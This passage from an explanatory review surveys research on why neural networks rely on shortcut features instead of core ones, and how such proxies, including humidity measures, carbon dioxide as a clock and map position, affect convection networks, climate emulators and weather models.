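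Each model's reliance on the shortcut feature relative to the core feature was measured on 900 probe cases that covered combinations of the two features evenly. The score is how closely the model's answers followed the sign of the shortcut feature, minus how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. A model that follows only the shortcut feature scores 1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1.

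The main experiments used fully connected networks with eight layers, 3,200 training cases and ten runs per setting. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the shortcut feature, which was amplified. With 64-fold amplification, they did so even when it was right only 85% of the time. At that setting, the bias grew with network depth. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Networks also favoured a feature nested under few nonlinear layers over one nested more deeply.

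The researchers then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. A circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature, and a square encoded the core feature. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the circle as the circle filled more pixels. When the circle was four times the size of the square, this bias persisted even when the circle was the less accurate predictor.

### What the kernel calculation adds

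During training, a very wide network behaves roughly like a simpler method whose output for a new input is a weighted combination of the training answers. The weights depend on how similar the inputs are, as measured by a fixed function called the **neural tangent kernel**. The kernel depends on the network's design, so researchers can use it to compare designs mathematically.

Hermann and colleagues derived the predictions of two-layer networks from their kernels. They then rescaled one feature at a time and calculated how strongly the predictions responded, a quantity they call the sensitivity ζ. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the first difference has the form

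|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = C · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)

where a is a feature's amplification, μ is the measure of predictivity from the data generator, and C is positive. Only the last bracket can change sign, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. Less predictivity can be offset by more availability. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, the weaker one comes out ahead once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24 times, that of the stronger.

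Real networks may not switch at 1.24, because the formula gives the direction of the bias, not its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, which suggests the effect is weak near the starting point. The derivation also assumes two layers and tightly clustered data, and it replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation.

### Birds, faces and balloons

The researchers also tested more natural images using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. They trained ResNet-18 to name the type of bird, kept the bird's predictivity at 99%, and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. A similar gap appeared in photographs of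 celebrities, where the network predicted the label "attractive" and could use smiling as a cue.

That comparison shows the effect of availability only by elimination, since predictivity cannot explain the gap. Changing the images gave more direct evidence. The network relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, filtered out its fine detail or added noise. The same changes affected a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and then had only its last layer trained, though pretraining reduced its dependence on the background.

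The rain forecaster faces the same problem if the company buys better data. Suppose it launches weather balloons that record temperature, humidity and wind at 50 heights. A meteorologist could calculate from each profile whether air is lifting, meaning rising and cooling to saturation. If this calculation predicted rain correctly on 95% of coastal days, against 90% for humidity at the ground, Li's condition would now favour lifting.

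To do that calculation from 50 sets of readings, a network would have to estimate how a rising parcel of air cools, compare the parcel with the surrounding air at each height, and allow for slower cooling once condensation begins. Ground humidity is a single input, so it needs no such calculation. If humidity at the lowest ten heights rises and falls together, the balloon's ten readings act like one feature amplified by √10, or about 3.2 times. Developers routinely rescale every input to the same spread, but this does not remove the redundancy.

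### Simplicity bias

Nesting resembles an older idea, that training finds simple rules before complicated ones. To make "simple" precise, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to reach the best accuracy a feature allows. Their artificial data combine three kinds of feature:

- In a **linear** feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1. One cut separates them.
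- A **noisy linear** feature is similar, but some cases from both classes fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1, where the feature carries no information.
- In a **slab** feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands. Five bands need four cuts, and seven need six.

One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-band "slab" features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which breaks its relation to the answer. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once did not change their accuracy or confidence. The results were the same with 249 slab features, and with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the same networks learned the slab features and reached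 100% accuracy.

Neural networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict better. In one artificial dataset, a noisy linear feature could reach 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature could reach 100%. The networks ignored the seven-band features and scored 94% to 95% on new cases. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. On the other artificial datasets, neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs, removed the bias toward simple features.

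Shah and colleagues also stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the photograph was the only cue. These datasets are much cleaner than real ones, and their simple feature is an extreme case. They show that a network can rely entirely on the simpler feature, but not how often this happens in practice.

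Simplicity bias predicts that a network trained on the balloon data will use "humid means rain" and ignore the profile, as long as a single humidity threshold predicts rain fairly well. It does not by itself explain why further training fails to improve on that rule. Shah and colleagues prove for a small network that gradient descent gives the linear feature a far larger weight than a three-band one, but their proof covers only a short period of training.

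### Gradient starvation

A network may fail to learn the better feature because the corrections made in training shrink once the proxy predicts well. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification (logistic loss is its two-class form), each case affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. If using humidity raises the forecast for a rainy day from 50% to 98%, that day's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The balloon profile for that day may contain a clear signal of lifting, but little error remains for the network to correct by learning it.

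Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect **gradient starvation**. They found that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of less frequent ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave it a formal definition. Let s be a feature's strength in the training data and z* the trained network's response to a feature. Feature i starves feature j if

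dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making feature i stronger weakens the final response to feature j. For a wide network in the kernel approximation, with two coupled features, they prove that the stronger one starves the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this sense mixes predictivity with availability.

A slight change in the training data can make a network ignore a variable it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lay very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different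 optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is still predictive in the test environment, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only fit noise.

Days when humidity misleads the network are an exception to the mechanism. The network gets them wrong, so they continue to produce large corrections. What it learns from them depends on how many there are and what else it can use to fit them.

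### Large margins and memorised exceptions

A network can use noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the core variable completely determines the answer, as hair colour does when the task is to recognise hair colour. They gave a linear model 300 inputs. One was the core variable, equal to the answer. Another was a shortcut that matched the answer 90% of the time, multiplied by ten. The other 298 were random noise.

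The model got all 1,000 training cases right. On new cases in which the shortcut matched the answer only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than random guessing. It relied on the shortcut even though another input predicted the answer perfectly.

A model's **margin** on a case is its output multiplied by the correct answer (+1 or −1), so it is large when the model is confidently right. When a linear model can fit all the training cases, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1. The core variable needs a weight of 1 to do this alone, while the amplified shortcut needs only 0.1. Size is measured by the sum of squared weights, so the shortcut's weight adds a hundredth as much.

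The shortcut gets one case in ten wrong, and the model fits those cases through the noise inputs. A weight pattern that matches one case's noise raises that case's margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d, but changes the margins of other cases by only about √d. With 300 noise inputs, the two effects are roughly 300 and 17. If the shortcut is sufficiently amplified, the exceptions are few and the noise inputs are numerous, relying on the shortcut and memorised noise takes smaller weights than relying on the core variable. Puli and colleagues prove this, and show that it can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training cases. The memorised pattern doesn't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

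If this account is right, shortcut reliance should fall when training pushes all margins toward the same value, because the core variable, unlike the shortcut, can give every case an equal margin. Puli and colleagues tested this with four modified losses on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and a set of online comments. They grouped cases by answer and shortcut value, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

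| Training loss | Waterbirds | Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Four margin-controlling losses | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |

The gains support the prediction, but each figure averages only two runs, and the standard model's score on the celebrity photographs differed by more than nine points between them. Changing the learning rate and weight decay also shifted that score by over 20 points, which Puli and colleagues attribute to these settings indirectly limiting the margins.

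### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues studied why a classifier might rely on a proxy even when the task makes the core variable easy to use. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, the core variable determines the answer, its distribution is the same in every environment, and the model receives it as a separate input. The proxy has only two values and is independent of the core variable within each class.

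In the smallest such task, the core input equals the answer and the proxy is +B or −B. Let w be the weight on the core input and v the weight on the proxy. A margin of 1 requires w + Bv ≥ 1 where the proxy agrees with the answer and w − Bv ≥ 1 where it does not. Adding the two gives w ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0, so the large-margin solution ignores the proxy. But in an experiment that sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, with an added two-valued input standing in for background colour, the large-margin classifier did rely on the proxy. Its accuracy on reversed colours fell steadily as the correlation between colour and class in the training data rose.

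The **geometric skew** explains the difference. Real classes contain varied examples, so separating more of them takes larger weights. The group in which the proxy misleads is small, so its examples are easier to separate. A classifier can use the proxy to separate the majority and the core input mainly for the minority, which takes smaller weights overall than separating every example by the core input.

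The **statistical skew** arises because training time is limited. From zero weights, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the input and the answer. This average is 1 for the core input and B(2p − 1) for a proxy that takes the values ±B and is right with probability p. If p is 0.9 and B is 1, the proxy has 80% of the core input's weight after the first step. Its share later shrinks, but so slowly that a model can still depend on it after any realistic amount of training.

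Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers of this kind do not rely on the proxy in easy-to-learn tasks when neither skew is present. Longer training should reduce the effect of a statistical skew, but it would not remove the effect of a geometric one, because the final solution itself uses the proxy.

### Which feature comes first, and whether the other follows

Work from 2026 follows the two features through training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, chose an answer that depends on whether two inputs differ, so that neither input predicts anything alone. A third input is the proxy, which disagrees with the answer in a share λ of cases. They trained a network with one hidden layer and proved how its weights develop:

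1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the proxy takes the sign that makes it useful.
2. The proxy's weights then grow exponentially. The core signal also grows, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the factor is 10.
3. The network becomes confident on the cases where the proxy works, and their corrections shrink. The core signal almost stops growing.

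If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the proxy works and 0% on cases where it fails. This happens even with enough data to learn the core signal without the proxy present.

The proof requires λ to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed and larger λ, the simulations had a different ending, as some units eventually picked up the core signal. An idealised calculation for a single unit gives the signal's growth rate in this case as

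2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The core signal grows at a rate of about 0.40 when exceptions make up 10% of cases and about 0.09 when they make up 1%, so it takes more than four times as long to grow by the same factor in the second case. The proxy remained in the network, with some units carrying the core signal and others the proxy. This helps methods that retrain only the last layer, since they need both features to be present.

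Networks trained on coloured digits learn in a similar order. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network learns the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit's shape becomes dominant only later. On such data, a developer who stops training early would get a model that relies more on the proxy.

### Where the accounts disagree

The findings conflict most sharply on linear models. Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in them, while the linear model of Puli and colleagues did worse than chance. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different losses and data. Hermann and colleagues trained their fully connected networks on squared error, which generally has one best solution for a linear model. Amplifying an input tenfold only divides its best weight by ten. Puli and colleagues used cross-entropy on data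 that many linear rules fit perfectly, so amplifying an input affects which rule training approaches. Neither result shows that linear models are safe or unsafe in general.

The margin account has a second challenger. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most cases in clusters that share the shortcut. The network learns directions toward large clusters faster. It also gives them more weight at the end, even with squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight for a cluster that holds a share π of the data, with its centre at distance m from the origin, is

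πm / (σ² + πm²)

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and σ² = 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the cases gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get 1. The scatter within clusters therefore turns an imbalance in numbers into an imbalance in influence. Lim and colleagues report that the preference can persist when training controls the margin, so a pull toward large margins cannot be the only cause.

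Puli and colleagues object to the earlier accounts. They argue that simplicity bias concerns the start of training and the choice between linear and nonlinear features, so it cannot explain why their model used one linear input instead of another. They accept that the penalty on large outputs from the gradient-starvation work succeeds on their task, but the assumptions behind its theory fail there, and they credit its success to more equal margins. They also point out that the geometric skew shows only that a classifier gives the proxy some weight, which need not cause errors.

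These explanations suggest different fixes for the balloon forecaster. If the network uses humidity because lifting is hard to compute, giving it a ready-made lifting variable should help. If it does so because humid rainy days vastly outnumber the exceptions, a better-balanced dataset may do more. The strict form of the margin theory does not apply, because even the best calculation of lifting is wrong on 5% of days.

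### Texture and shape

The standard example of availability in images is a preference for texture over shape. Robert Geirhos and collaborators made it famous in 2019 with the **cue-conflict test**, which uses images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly name the shape, but ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025).

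Part of this result comes from how the images are made. The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, so it occupies far more pixels than the outline. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background without changing the shape, the models' shape scores rose. This fits the experiment with the circle and the square, and it means that the test scores depend partly on how much of the image the designers gave each cue.

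Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model's choice between conflicting cues does not show which cues it needs on ordinary images, so they removed one cue at a time. To destroy shape, they cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt overall shape and a finer one to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

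| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, such as the contours of parts. Modern training reduced that dependence without changing the architecture. However, by the researchers' measures, the filter removed only about half of the texture, while fine shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. The comparison between cues therefore probably understates the role of texture, and the comparison between models is more reliable.

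Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the original test. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. The score is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 20 categories that people can recognise clearly by shape or by texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new test, almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one. The new images show each cue cleanly, which makes the measurement clearer but less informative about photographs in which the cues compete.

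A convolutional network with basic training tends to follow texture when texture fills the image and contradicts the shape, but the broader claim that these networks are inherently biased toward texture has not held up. Researchers have begun to word their results accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for instance, describes a change in its model's cue-conflict results as a shift of preference toward shape, not as a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

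The features a network relies on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design from scratch on medical and satellite images, the medical models depended more on colour and the satellite models more on texture. Texture may not be a shortcut for satellite images, because fields and residential areas differ largely in their repeating surface patterns.

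## Humidity and location in weather and climate models

The invented rain model relied on a humidity reading that accompanied rain on the coast but fog in the valley. Networks inside real climate models have had a similar problem with humidity, but there the change comes from temperature. As the planet warms, the same amount of water vapour leaves the air further from forming a cloud. Global weather-forecasting networks can also rely on location, which predicts a great deal on today's Earth.

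### Two measures of humidity

**Specific humidity** is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. **Saturation** is the state in which vapour condenses as fast as liquid water evaporates, so extra vapour normally turns into drops. **Relative humidity** is the specific humidity as a percentage of its value at saturation for the same temperature and pressure.

The maximum rises steeply with temperature. To leave liquid water, a molecule needs enough energy to break away from its neighbours, and at everyday temperatures very few have it. A small rise in temperature increases their number considerably. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives the growth rate of the vapour pressure at saturation, e:

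(1/e) · de/dT = L / (R·T²)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (about 2.5 million joules), and R is the gas constant of water vapour (about 461 joules per kilogram per kelvin). The formula gives growth of 6.5% per degree at 15 °C and about 6% at 27 °C. Because this percentage falls only slowly as temperature rises, e grows almost exponentially. At a fixed pressure, the maximum specific humidity is nearly proportional to e, so it also grows almost exponentially. The table shows the maximum specific humidity at sea level and the relative humidity of air that holds 5 grams of vapour per kilogram.

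| Temperature | Maximum specific humidity | Relative humidity at 5 g/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 5.4 g/kg | 93% |
| 15 °C | 10.5 g/kg | 47% |
| 25 °C | 19.7 g/kg | 25% |
| 35 °C | 35.2 g/kg | 14% |

Cloud formation depends more on how close air is to saturation than on how much vapour it holds. Air with 11.6 grams of vapour per kilogram has a relative humidity of 80% at 20 °C and 33% at 35 °C. Air cools as it rises, and the cooler air forms cloud after rising about 450 metres, the hotter air after about 2,300. A model that learned in a cool climate to predict cloud above 11 grams per kilogram would forecast too much cloud in a hot one.

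Relative humidity is a core variable for only some tasks, however. In the valley example, the fog had a relative humidity near 100% and no rain fell. At 5 °C that air would hold only about 5 grams of vapour per kilogram, so specific humidity could have distinguished the cold fog from a mild front off the sea. Which measure is more stable depends on what the model predicts and where it will be used.

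### Networks that stand in for convection

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically about 100 kilometres wide. Convection, the rise of warm, moist air in clouds and storms, happens on scales of about a kilometre, so the model cannot simulate it directly. Modellers add a scheme that estimates how much convection heats and moistens the air at each height of a column. A neural network can learn to make these estimates from a finer simulation.

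In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues tested whether such networks still work when the climate changes. They used three atmosphere models, which simulate a planet covered entirely by ocean, an Earth with continents, and a nearly global ocean at high resolution. They ran the first two with surface temperatures 4 K (4 °C) below and 4 K above a reference climate. For the third, they had only two climates, 4 K apart. They trained each network on the cold climate and then applied it to the warm one.

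Some networks received the raw inputs, and others received versions that the researchers had rescaled so that their values would be distributed similarly in every climate:

- **Humidity:** relative humidity replaced specific humidity. Most of its values lie between 0 and 1 in any climate.
- **Temperature:** the buoyancy of an idealised rising plume, which does not mix with the air around it, replaced the temperature at each height. Buoyancy is closely connected to whether convection occurs.
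- **Evaporation:** the researchers adjusted the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface for how far the air near the surface is from saturation. What remains depends mainly on the wind and the density of the air.

The table gives the mean squared error, in W²/m⁴, on the ocean planet's cold climate, on its warm climate, and on a cold planet with continents. The models were trained only on the ocean planet's cold climate.

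| Model | Same climate, held-out data | 8 K warmer | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs, regularised | 198 | 483 | 224 |

In the cold climate, the errors of the networks with raw and rescaled inputs differed by less than 2%, so an in-distribution test would have shown little difference between them. In the warm climate, the raw network's error was five times that of the rescaled one.

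The square root of each error in the table gives a typical error in watts per square metre. This rose from about 13 to 47 for the raw network and from 13 to 21 for the rescaled one. Part of the increase is unavoidable because the warm climate is harder to predict. Even a raw network trained directly on it had a squared error of 362, or a typical error of about 19. The rescaled network's squared error was within 17% of 362, although it had not trained on any warm data.

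The researchers rescaled the inputs one at a time. In the warm tropics, relative humidity brought the largest gain, cutting the error by a factor of five to ten. Plume buoyancy then reduced the error for all four quantities the network predicts. The evaporation input helped with three of them, but it improved predictions of heating by sunlight only in the cold climate.

The raw network's error in the warm climate also rose as it trained longer in the cold one, while its error on cold data fell. A developer who watched only the cold error would have continued training. For the rescaled network, the warm error mostly fell along with the cold error.

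Two common ways to prevent overfitting are dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Using both raised the raw network's error in the warm climate to 3,225. Linear regression, which has far fewer parameters, was less accurate than the raw network in the cold climate but much more accurate in the warm one.

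Rescaling did not help in every case. Networks trained on the cold planet with continents and tested on the cold ocean planet had an error of 312 with rescaled inputs and 247 with raw inputs. Adding dropout and batch normalisation to the rescaled network reduced its error to 229. Rescaling accounts for a change in temperature, but this test changed the surface instead.

The choice of rescaling also used some information about other climates. The researchers ranked the candidates by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate on the ocean planet, and only then tested them at the full 8 K. A developer with data from one climate could not make that comparison, though physics alone would suggest relative humidity. Rescaling helped even when networks were trained on a mixture of cold and warm simulations, lowering their error in about 95% of the comparisons.

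### Running the network inside the climate model

Beucler and colleagues compared each prediction separately with the result from the finer simulation. When a convection network runs inside a climate model, the heating it predicts changes the winds, clouds and temperatures it receives at the next step, so small errors can build up.

Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, ran this kind of test in ARP-GEM, a global atmosphere model. They trained networks on one simulated year to imitate the model's existing convection scheme. The scheme is active in only about a tenth of the columns, so one network predicts whether convection occurs and a second calculates its effect. The researchers then replaced the original scheme's heating and moistening with the networks' output, ran the model for five years, and compared the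 results with those of the same model using its original scheme.

The researchers built one version with specific humidity as an input and another with relative humidity. In today's climate, both scored the same on data from a separate simulated year. The researchers then raised the sea surface temperature by 4 K everywhere and ran both versions in the model.

With specific humidity, the precipitation error was 0.651 mm a day in today's climate and 0.976 in the warmer one. Relative humidity lowered the error in the warmer climate to 0.845, removing about two fifths of that increase. It also reduced the error in the heat radiated to space from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre. However, the version with specific humidity better reproduced the average pattern of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Germain and colleagues suggest that the version with relative humidity may have produced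 too much liquid water in its clouds, but they did not investigate this.

The gain is much smaller than the fivefold difference on the ocean planet. The warming was half as large, and Germain and colleagues rescaled only humidity. They attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to the other inputs, whose ranges also change with the climate. The ocean-planet study also measured errors in the heating of individual columns, while Germain and colleagues measured errors in a five-year map of rain, where the rest of the climate model can amplify or offset the network's effects. For scale, the original ARP-GEM model differs from observed precipitation by about 1 mm a day.

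Germain and colleagues then trained the relative-humidity version on the warmer climate and ran it in today's. It did better than the network trained on today's climate had done in the warmer one. They point out that O'Gorman and Dwyer reported the same asymmetry in 2018, and that those results offer an explanation. In a world 4 K warmer, air columns outside the tropics resemble today's tropical columns, so training data from that world include columns like those of both today's tropics and the future tropics, whereas data from today's climate include only the former.

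Training on warm simulations is therefore one practical remedy, although their quality limits what a network can learn from them. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a newer convection network that improved the range of rainfall intensities in its climate model. The paper similarly concludes that, to use the network for climate change, developers would need to train it on warmer or colder climates or give it inputs whose distribution changes little between climates. Such inputs can come from physics, as relative humidity does, or a model can learn them from data.

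### Shortcut or extrapolation

Specific humidity can be a local proxy for cloud because warmer air needs more vapour to become saturated. At 20 °C, 14.5 grams of vapour per kilogram saturates the air. The same amount gives a relative humidity of 78% at 24 °C and only 62% at 28 °C. A network that predicted cloud from specific humidity alone would therefore be wrong in a warmer climate.

But the networks also received the temperature and pressure, from which relative humidity can be calculated, and within each simulator the same physics produced the right answers in both climates. Over the full set of inputs, this is a covariate shift. The networks may have learned a good approximation to a curved function over the range of the training data, and the approximation may have failed outside that range. This would be extrapolation rather than a shortcut, much like the earlier example of mountain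 air colder than any in the coastal records.

Much of the evidence suggests that extrapolation caused the errors. Beucler and colleagues' raw networks made their largest errors in the tropics of the warm simulations, where surface temperatures were higher than anywhere in the cold ones. Beucler and colleagues also cite an earlier convection network that worked in climates 1 to 2 K warmer than its training climate but made large errors in one 4 K warmer. Networks trained on warm simulations also worked in today's climate, as one would expect if the range of the training data were the problem.

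Other results are more consistent with reliance on a proxy. Beucler and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to compare raw and rescaled networks trained on the warm ocean planet. In the raw network, predicted heating at one height depended on temperature and humidity throughout the lower atmosphere. Some of this is physically reasonable, since plumes rise from the surface. But moisture high in the column also seemed to affect moistening further down, and the researchers suspect this link is not causal. Temperature and humidity at neighbouring heights rise and fall together, so a network can use values at one height in place of those at another. In the rescaled network, most of the influence came from nearby heights.

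The raw network trained on the warm ocean planet also had an error of 386 on the cold one, compared with 199 for the rescaled network. Many of the cold planet's columns should have had counterparts in the warm training data, so the near-doubling is hard to explain by extrapolation alone. However, the cold planet's highest latitudes were colder than anything on the warm one, so the larger error does not prove that the network relied on a shortcut.

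Researchers could distinguish the explanations by sorting the warm columns by whether their combination of temperature and humidity occurred in training. They would need to check the combination because each value can be familiar while the two together are new. If the network makes errors only in unfamiliar columns, the problem is extrapolation, but if it also makes errors in familiar ones, it is using something whose relation to convection has changed.

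Germain and colleagues' setting allows a more direct test, because the original scheme can supply the right answer for any input. One could take a column from today's climate, slightly change the humidity at a single height, and give the altered column to both the scheme and the network. If the network used humidity at that height as a proxy, its output would change where the scheme's did not, even though every value remained within the range of the training data. Neither study reports such a test. On the evidence so far, extrapolation explains most of the failure in warm climates, and proxies may add to it.

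### Carbon dioxide as a clock

A climate emulator offers a clearer case of a proxy. An emulator is a neural network that reproduces the behaviour of a climate model with much less computation. It starts from the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats this to simulate decades. The ACE2 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, works in six-hour steps. It receives sea surface temperatures at each step, and some versions also receive the carbon dioxide concentration.

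Carbon dioxide and temperature have both risen almost continuously since the training records began. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) explain that an emulator trained on this history can use the carbon dioxide concentration to infer roughly which year it is, and therefore roughly how warm the air should be. It can then reproduce past warming without learning how either the gas or the ocean warms the air.

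In a physics-based model, a warmer ocean warms the air above the sea and then the land, even with carbon dioxide held at its pre-industrial level. Yermakov and colleagues report that ACE2-SHiELD, one of the ACE2 versions that take carbon dioxide concentration as an input, did not warm at the expected rate when researchers held the concentration at its 1979 value. When only carbon dioxide changed, ACE2-SOM, another version, changed its estimate of reflected and emitted radiation in physically wrong ways. Its developers had attributed this to training data in which carbon dioxide and the state of the atmosphere never varied independently.

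In the ACE2-SHiELD case, the relationship between the 1979 concentration and sea temperature had changed. Ordinary extrapolation does not explain the result, because the concentration itself is an ordinary value from the historical record.

The AI Model Intercomparison Project, a shared comparison of AI climate models, responded by excluding carbon dioxide from the inputs. ACE2-ERA5, which had carbon dioxide as an input, had reproduced the historical warming. Its successor without that input, ACE2.1-ERA5, underestimated the warming even over the years on which it had trained, although it received sea temperatures. Other models captured most of the trend under the same rules, including NeuralGCM, which combines equations for large-scale air movement with learned components, so the inputs contained enough information to do so. Removing carbon dioxide as a proxy showed that ACE2.1 had not properly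 learned the relation between sea temperatures and warming.

Sea surface temperature has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its long-term trend is small compared with its swings between seasons and years. To try to reduce the dependence on any single input, Yermakov and colleagues randomly blanked out between 0 and 20 of the model's 43 inputs at each training step and still required it to predict everything. They trained on data from 1979–2008 and compared the result with the same model trained without masking. Both versions predicted temperatures as departures from the global average and received that average as a separate input.

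| Measure for the air near the surface | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the warming trend, 1979–2008 | −0.061 K per decade | −0.015 K per decade |
| Error in the warming trend, 2015–2024 | −0.279 K per decade | −0.177 K per decade |
| Typical error in annual temperature, 2015–2024 | 0.40 K | 0.27 K |

The masked model had a higher training loss throughout, since predicting a hidden variable is harder, but it simulated the climate better. It still underestimated recent warming by a wide margin, and the total water content of its air drifted further from the record than the unmasked model's. Ten years is also a short period for estimating a trend. The experiment shows that the unmasked model depended too much on particular inputs, but it can't identify which ones because the masks were random.

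The historical record makes such problems hard to avoid. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, notes that there has been only one history of slow warming, in which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together. A model trained on that history may learn correlations that fail in any other climate. The review says developers should at least give each influence its own input and ensure that a model's response to each can be identified when the others stay fixed. Controlled simulations can supply combinations of influences missing from the record, but a network trained on them learns the simulator's behaviour, which may differ from the Earth's.

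In the intercomparison project, several models reproduced the main features of 1979–2024 but diverged when the organisers warmed the whole ocean uniformly. Such failures can change practical advice. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) warmed the sea by 4 K in three atmosphere models and searched each for the pattern of ocean cooling that would best restore the climate on land. In NeuralGCM and JAX-GCM, which both solve physical equations for air movement, the best pattern cooled a band around 45° north the most. In LUCIE, a purely learned emulator, it cooled that band less than any other, by 2.7 K, and cooled the bands around 20° north and south by more than 4 K. The study suggests that the unfamiliar warmth may have caused LUCIE's different result, but does not prove it.

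### Position on the map

On the present Earth, location is a very good predictor of climate. The tropics are warmer than the middle latitudes, the Sahara is dry, and mountains stay in the same place. A global forecasting network receives a map in which every value has a fixed position, so it can learn that one region is hotter or stormier than another without learning why.

Designers sometimes give a model location on purpose. In one of Beucler and colleagues' three simulators, the network received distance from the equator as a stand-in for sunlight. This was harmless there because that simulation keeps the sun permanently at the equinox and has no day or night. In a world with seasons, sunlight at the same distance from the equator would differ between June and December, so the substitute would fail.

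One way to detect this reliance is to move all the network's inputs consistently around the globe, including the land, the sea temperatures and the sunlight. Because the atmosphere obeys the same physics everywhere, a deterministic model that generalises in space should then give its original forecast, moved in the same way, apart from rounding errors. Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) built three such tests in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*. They reversed all the data from north to south, reversed them from east to west, and rotated them by 180 degrees of longitude.

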